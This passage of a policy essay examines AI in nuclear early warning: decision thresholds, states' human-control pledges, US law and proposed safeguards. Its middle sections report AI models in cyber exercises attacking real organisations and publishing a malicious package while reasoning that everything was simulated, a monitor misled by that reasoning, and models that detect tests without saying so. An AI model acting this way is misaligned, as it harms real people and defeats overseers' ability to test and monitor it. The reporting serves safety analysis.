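The two tasks are related, but a model's choice of action reveals little about its judgement of the facts. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a 2018 paper on warning systems, describes the problem as a trade-off between false alerts and missed attacks, where a warning that comes too late also counts as a miss. In the simplest version of that trade-off, a judge should confirm an attack only if

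probability of attack > F ÷ (F + M)

where F is the harm from confirming a false alarm and M is the harm from missing a real attack. If F is nine times M, the judge should confirm only above 90 percent. Two models that both put the chance of attack at 60 percent could then give opposite advice because they weigh the harms differently. Two others could give the same advice for unrelated reasons. The share of nuclear options in the benchmark mixes estimates with values in this way, much as Petrov's interviews leave it unclear whether he doubted the computer or feared the consequences of believing it.

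A useful test would therefore have the model estimate the probability first and leave the response to someone else. It would also let the model request more information, which the benchmark did not. During an alarm the best first move is often to check another sensor, and a test that doesn't allow this would penalise good practice. In a small rerun that added "none of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, usually to combine the listed courses of action or attach conditions to them.

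Past false alarms are hard to use in such a test. Accounts of Petrov's false alarm are widespread online and almost certainly in every large model's training data, so a model shown five missiles from Montana in September 1983 could give the right answer from memory. Testers would have to invent alarms or thoroughly disguise the old ones. They would also have to include simulated attacks, despite the training-data problem that creates.

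The test should use current models, because Jensen and colleagues say their findings hold only for the versions they tested. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released two stronger models in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A stronger model may judge a crisis better, but it may also be better at noticing that the crisis is a test.

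### When models took the real internet for a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The models were told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach the real internet. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

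Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that this explanation relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue the task.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them single pieces of the evidence without the history of the task.

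In another incident, an unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was looking at a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, although in most reruns it kept going. In a third, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not yet studied it in the same depth.

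Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so the incident could not be blamed on a faulty set-up. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

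### What this could mean in a warning centre

Warning centres run exercises, and in 1979 test data reached the live screens. A program that does not revise the description it starts with might dismiss a real attack after being told that an exercise is under way, or dismiss signs of a stray test after being told that its data are live.

The experiment with single pieces of evidence suggests that, as a precaution, a warning centre could give one copy of a model only the sensor data, give another copy the data and a full account of the crisis, and compare their readings. If only the second copy reports an attack, the crew would know that the account was the main influence on its reading. That influence might be justified, since context belongs in the calculation, but the crew could then examine it.

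A second program is a less reliable check if it reads the first one's explanation. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the danger because it relied on the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Two programs that agree for this reason don't provide independent confirmation, just as two screens fed by the same faulty chip don't.

These incidents are only an analogy for nuclear warning. The models were searching for a piece of data, in runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work, and treating the situation as unreal helped them continue. A program that assesses an alarm has no comparable incentive unless its designers create one, for instance by rewarding it for raising few false alarms. The instructions in Anthropic's exercises were also false, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released versions. Mythos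 5 was also an outlier. In a recreation of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models often suspect that they are being tested even when nobody has told them. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 came out, AISI found that in 96 percent of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A model can consider this without believing it or acting on it, so a figure from Anthropic's own audit, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), is a better guide to the effect on behaviour. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema complains,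 this figure still doesn't show which way the choices changed or by how much.

Whether a model makes more or fewer errors when it suspects a test matters a great deal for a warning role. In an invented example, a model misjudges one alarm in 1,000 when it suspects a test and one in 50 when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases but only 10 percent of live ones. Testers would measure an error rate of about 1.8 in 1,000, but the rate on duty would be about 18 in 1,000, ten times higher. If the two error rates were swapped, the tests would make the model look worse than it was.

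Reading what the model writes would not show which applies. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time in AISI's trials but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

The models in the nuclear games may also have used nuclear weapons so freely, as people do in games, because they could tell that the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says the situation is simulated. This seems right for a warning role in particular, because a model on duty could wrongly conclude that a real alarm was a drill. Past warnings would make that conclusion look likely, since every nuclear attack that has ever appeared on a warning screen has been false.

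Running a model on the live sensor feed, with nobody acting on its answers, would partly get around the problem. The five or six real missiles that American crews see in a month would then test it under working conditions. Because all of them would be harmless, the test could show how often a model wrongly confirms an attack but not how often it would miss one.

### Whether models would be steadier than frightened people

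The best argument for giving models some part in the judgement is that they do not get frightened, tired or ashamed of being wrong, as people sometimes do. A program would not feel the stress that the crew of the *Vincennes* did, lose attention during a quiet night or have a career to protect. In earlier work, Payne argued that machines lack the emotional basis of human judgement about war, "for better and for worse".

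The evidence so far gives this argument limited support. Most of the models in the benchmark did not react significantly to the sentences about national survival, which is the sort of steadiness the argument's supporters have in mind. But the same models often changed their answers when only chance and the order of the options differed, and GPT-5.2 played very differently once a game had a deadline. Even if a model feels no fear, it has learned from text written by people who did. In the one comparison with people cited here, by Lamparth and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the human experts, though the models were from 2024 and the experts were not under attack.

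Fear can sometimes help people make the right decision. If Petrov was influenced by his reluctance to start a third world war, it pushed him towards the right answer.

A fair test would give crews and models the same alarms, some false and some simulated attacks, and then change one detail at a time. A good judge should think an attack much less likely on learning that an independent sensor that should have seen the missiles shows nothing. The judge's estimate should stay the same when the report adds that the nation's survival is at stake, or when someone repeats the question. The results would support the argument if models met both requirements more often than crews did. Taking a majority vote over many runs would make the models' answers to a repeated question more consistent, but it would not correct an error that every run shares.

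The benchmark has no human baseline, so Jensen and colleagues want to collect experts' answers to its scenarios. For nuclear early warning, those experts would have to be serving crews, answering under a time limit at the end of a night shift. Comparing models with rested specialists would leave out the fear and fatigue that the argument is about.

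## Promises of human control and ways to make them hold

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The promises cover different parts of the chain from sensor to decision, and the states have not agreed on any way to check them.

### What the seven states have said

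The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements. The last column of the table gives an interpretation of whether each statement covers assessing an attack.

| State | Date | Wording | Covers the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Unclear |
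| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes |
| United States | October 2022 | A human in the loop, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Yes |
| United States, China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
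| Pakistan | Undated reply to a UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |
| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | No |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, more loosely |
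| Russia | May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Unclear |

The American promise of October 2022 began as a minor item. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he suggested a statement on AI while working at the White House in mid-2021. He said defense officials found the idea odd, and he thinks it got into the 2022 nuclear policy review almost because they had bigger things to argue about. A national commission on AI had recommended a promise that only humans would authorise nuclear use. The review's promise also covered the actions that inform the president's decision.

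The Trump administration reaffirmed that policy in May 2026, in a report for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but left out the words "all actions critical to". The 2022 wording requires a person to take part in every critical step of informing the president, while a government could claim to meet the 2026 wording with one person somewhere in the process. The words may have been cut only for length, since the report promises to "retain" the practice.

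At a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, Pakistan went further than its own statement by joining the United States, Britain and France in endorsing a document that covers "informing" as well. Four of the seven states have therefore accepted language that covers the assessment, while China, India and Russia have not clearly done so.

Such language can also be dropped. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that it was in the original draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI but not in the published version.

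The states also disagree about terms. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding of "human in the loop" or "human control". Pakistan uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but Russia opposes putting it into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems that use AI will stay under human oversight and will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

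### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed their sentence on human control in Lima on 16 November 2024 (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Pranay Vaddi, a former White House director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that the sentence was much simpler and less expansive than the American policy. He counted it as a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but would not call it an agreement.

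Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

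No written statement after the talks included Bessent's version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

The two presidents did agree to a written declaration with President Putin that day. It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would have to comply with it.

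The 2024 sentence therefore remains the clearest written statement that the United States and China share on AI and nuclear weapons. Even if both governments signed Bessent's account, it would not cover how alarms are judged, because it concerns only the launching of operations.

### What American law requires

Congress put part of the policy into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The relevant section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy and does not ban anything. In it, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use, which covers the steps after the president decides. For the steps before, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, while asking for care.

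A stricter text has stalled in the Senate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Slotkin's office had proposed a similar ban in March in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). The House passed its own defence bill in July, but a vote to open debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) could still compare the House bill only with the committee's text.

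Neither ban would apply to an attack assessment. Elsewhere, the Senate committee's draft would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous systems, and that the systems record how they select targets. The committee wrote those rules mainly for the use of force.

### The step that most promises miss

Suppose software rates an alarm as a real attack, an officer forwards the rating without examining it, and the president believes it and orders a launch. The United States would have kept to its 2024 statement with China, because the president made the decision, and followed section 1638, because people carried out the order. Only the promises about "informing" might have been broken, depending on whether forwarding a rating counts as being "in the loop", a term no state has publicly defined.

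The president is free to doubt the assessment, as a supporter of the narrower promises could point out, and that is a reason to keep a person at the end of the chain. But a president with a few minutes on a conference call cannot examine a satellite picture and depends on someone else having done so.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams writes that it is unclear what human control means if decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that people need it to keep up.

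### Strategic Command, its supporters and its critics

US Strategic Command already uses AI widely. According to Kimball, its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse and interpret "vast data streams". He did not say whether those streams include missile warnings. Scharre and Depp think nuclear operations are a low priority for the Pentagon's AI work, which suggests that much of the command's AI use is in planning and intelligence. In August Correll also called for protecting the integrity of the information used to make decisions.

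Others also favour AI for analysis but not for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but that responsible governments cannot leave that decision to a computer. McGuire goes further and wants AI throughout nuclear command and control. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits from AI in planning and maintenance and suggests using it to strengthen human oversight.

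Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants binding limits because governments can change their policies at will. He would keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets and keep any early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority. The *SAM AI Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, would class any use of AI relating to nuclear command and control as "high-consequence".

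Both camps oppose letting a machine order a launch. They differ over whether AI can do the analysis without also making the judgement. Kimball's physical separation is sensible, since a program cannot fire a missile it has no connection to. But it would not keep a mistaken assessment from reaching the launch decision, because a person would pass it on.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Some of the eight possible safeguards below are official practice or formal proposals, and others are inferred from the failures of past alarms.

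### A human assessment before the machine's

The program would start work as soon as an alarm arrived, but its answer would stay hidden until an officer had recorded their own. This would address automation bias and leave a record of whether the crew had judged the alarm or just forwarded a label.

The delay should be small because the officer has to look at the evidence anyway. The crew has three minutes in Blair's timeline, so the officer might spend the first 90 seconds looking only at the sensor data.

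The officer may still abandon a correct first answer, as some participants in the West Point experiment did, so the crew should send both the first and final assessments up the chain. The officer's view would also not be fully independent if software had already removed tracks from the screen.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the officer and the program disagree. Requiring both to agree before issuing an attack warning would reduce false alarms but increase missed attacks. If each misses one real attack in 50 and their errors are independent, this rule would miss about one in 25. Reporting both answers would avoid the extra misses but give the commander a less clear message.

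### Uncertainty and sensor faults on the display

Petrov's computer showed a reliability rating of "highest" but no warning about the angle of the sun. A better display would list the sensors behind the alarm, their known faults and their operating conditions. It would show the strength of the sensor evidence separately from the prior probability of attack, so that officers didn't count a crisis in both. It would also show when the next sensor should be able to detect the missiles. In 1983, Petrov could then have seen that it was too early for the radars to confirm or rule out an attack.

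A program can warn only of the sources of error its designers thought to include, which badly limits the safeguard. The Soviet designers had not prepared their software for that night's lighting, so their display would have shown no fault.

A crew can also trust a percentage too much, as the West Point cadets did an adviser they were told was well tested. Kimball quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, as warning that combining data with AI "may create false confidence". Plain facts such as "one satellite, near the day-night line" are safer, because the crew can check them.

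### Independent confirmation

The United States looks for confirmation from a second sensor based on different physics, which protects against a fault in the first. AI could weaken this protection without anyone changing the rule. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, an error in the model can look like agreement between the sensors. A stricter rule would count a confirmation only if the second sensor's data reached a person without passing through the software that interprets the first sensor's data.

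The usual objection is that radar confirmation comes late. An enemy could also attack the radars first. A crew that took every lack of radar reports as a sign of a false alarm would then dismiss a real attack, so the display has to show whether a radar is working but detecting nothing or has stopped reporting.

### Drills with false alarms

In these drills, a crew would work a normal shift in a simulator and at some point receive a wrong answer from the program, which would label a harmless event an attack or a real attack harmless. The crew would keep practising skills that automation might otherwise erode, such as reading raw sensor data, and would see how the program fails.

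Congress could help supply the material. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures and near misses in military AI, and the House bill would create a similar reporting programme. Neither would necessarily include nuclear warning systems, whose failures are usually secret.

Drills also carry risks. In November 1979, test software put a false attack on American warning screens, and a crew used to drills might mistake a real alarm for another drill. A separate simulator solves the first problem, and a rule that the live system never carries exercises would reduce the second. It is less certain that the training would work, because there seems to be no published trial of it with warning crews.

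### A ban on AI-only attack assessments

This rule would fill the gap in the promises by requiring a named officer to examine the evidence and take responsibility for the conclusion before any report could go to national leaders as an attack assessment. The American promise of 2022 arguably implies this already, but a written rule would define the officer's duties.

But an officer under pressure could sign whatever the program produced, and the state would still have complied. The ban is therefore weak unless it also requires the officer to look at something other than the program's conclusion, such as the sensor picture or a report from a radar site.

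A total ban on unreviewed alarms would leave the president with nothing if the crew were dead or cut off, or if a weapon disguised as a satellite left only a few minutes to respond. It would be better to send the raw alarm, labelled as not reviewed by a person. Warning data already reached several American command posts directly in 1980, so the rule should restrict the status a report is given.

### Fail-safe reviews

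A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new generation of these reviews that takes AI into account.

Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews may have relied on. Systems may not behave as their designers intended, human judgement may no longer be central, and ordinary testing may not show whether the technology works. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the technology. A review could bring the two groups together.

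Reviews are best at finding faults in how parts of a system connect. Careful reviewers in 1978 might have noticed that NORAD could run test software on computers connected to live displays. Today, reviewers could look for a database that supplies both a conventional targeting system and a warning centre.

But they are slow, and software changes quickly. A review every five years would be of little use for a model that the military replaces every six months. Each major change to the software could trigger a smaller review, but that would take many more people with both kinds of expertise and the necessary clearances. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's testing office to check autonomous systems, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

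### Crisis hotlines

A hotline lets one government ask another about a launch, or announce one in advance. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the November summit Xi proposed a crisis mechanism that would also include Russia, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

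Aalok Mehta of CSIS doubted beforehand how useful an AI hotline would be. He told the Los Angeles Times that it would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). A message can be sent without reaching the people who need it, as happened in 1995 when Norway's launch notice never reached the Russian radar crew.

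A more basic weakness of hotlines is that a government that had launched a surprise attack would deny it. Since an innocent government would give the same answer, a denial should barely change the estimated probability of attack. A hotline helps more when the other side admits something, such as that a missile has gone off course or that an automated system has raised an alert by mistake. Notices sent before a launch are better still, because they give the crew a detail to check against the sensor data.

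### Giving up reliance on launch under attack

A state could plan to retaliate after the first explosions, with forces that survive them. Its leaders would no longer have to decide before the incoming warheads reached its silos, so they could wait for more evidence when an alarm was doubtful. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Of the eight safeguards, only this one removes much of the pressure that makes machine judgement attractive.

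The main objection is that the option helps deter a first strike, which is why Chambers and colleagues want to keep it. Giving it up would also do little about an attack on the leadership unless someone with authority survived to respond.

Retiring the silo missiles would remove the target, but the law forbids it. Every year since fiscal 2017, Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles, and it recently wrote the rule into the permanent US Code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

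A president could change the plan without changing the force. The missiles could still launch quickly, so an enemy could never be certain they would stay in their silos. Much of the deterrent effect would remain, but a rival would get little reassurance from a change it could not see.

### Whether anyone could check

Nuclear arms control has relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a treaty that banned a class of medium-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

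No such measurement exists for a promise about AI. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining a model's internals are not mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even perfect methods could not guarantee the promise, since a state could install different software after the inspectors left. Inspection would also require the state to let rivals into its most secret network. Vaddi calls the way each country integrates AI into its armed forces a well-kept secret, and Lin suggests that states rely on limits they impose on themselves.

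Measures short of verification might still help. Kimball proposes that states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting agreed limits. A state could lie in its reports to the expert group, but it would have to say what it meant by human control, and other states could ask about what it left out.

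Checking is much easier inside a country. If officers had to record an assessment before seeing the program's, the system could log when they did each. A cleared inspector could then see whether officers had followed the rule and how often they had changed their answers. The inspector could also easily find any officer who agreed with the program in every case within two seconds. Congress could require this without asking for anything from Russia or China.

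Verification may also matter less here than it does for limits on weapons. Secretly keeping extra missiles gives a state an advantage, but secretly letting a machine judge alarms gains it a few minutes at most and risks starting a war by mistake, so the state has its own reason to keep the promise. That reason weakens if its leaders fear that a rival's machines give the rival a decisive lead in speed, and a promise that can't be verified does little to remove that fear.

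### One false alarm with and without the safeguards

This example is a hypothetical false alarm during a conventional war between the United States and Russia. A new satellite registers sunlight on high clouds as 20 missiles launched from a Russian missile field. The timings follow Blair's list, and the probabilities come from the illustrative sensor used earlier. The first version has none of the eight safeguards, so it is worse than today's American system, which already seeks confirmation from a second sensor.

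**Without the safeguards.** By minute 2 the program displays "attack, 91 percent". Its prior probability of attack, 1 in 100, already accounts for the war, but the screen does not show this. The officer, who has never seen the program make a serious mistake, counts the war a second time and reports high confidence at minute 4. The president joins the call by minute 9 and hears at minute 10 that an attack is under way. Nobody mentions that the warning comes from one satellite. The radars should detect any missiles by minute 15, but the procedure does not require anyone to ask whether they have. The president must decide by minute 17 or risk losing the silo missiles.

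The president might still refuse to launch. But the outcome would depend on whether one person doubted a report presented with confidence, and a launch would break neither the 2024 statement nor section 1638.

**With the safeguards**, the crew looks at the sensor picture before seeing the program's answer. The officer, who has practised on reflections in the simulator, sees no growing rocket plume and records "doubtful" after 90 seconds. The program then reports strong sensor evidence, but its display shows that this evidence comes from one satellite looking almost towards the sun, and that the radars should detect any missiles by minute 15. At minute 4 the officer reports medium confidence and passes on both assessments.

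Medium confidence is enough to bring the president onto the call. Someone uses the hotline, but Moscow's denial of a launch changes little. At minute 15 the radars are working and detect nothing, so the chance of attack falls to about 9 percent. Minute 17 passes without an order because the war plan does not depend on saving the silo missiles. At minute 30 there are no explosions. A fail-safe review later traces the fault, and the alarm becomes part of the next drill.

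The safeguards work well in this version partly because only one sensor is wrong. Suppose instead that test data enter a computer that supplies both the satellite and radar displays. The officer sees missiles on both, and the program puts the chance of attack at about 99.99 percent. A phone call to a radar site might expose the error, as it helped to do in 1979. If nobody makes that call, the ban on AI-only assessments does not help, because a person has examined the evidence and agrees with the program. The plan to wait would still prevent a launch.

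Under that plan, the president would wait even if the attack were real and the radars had confirmed it by minute 15. The president could then lose many of the silo missiles and would have to retaliate mainly with submarines.
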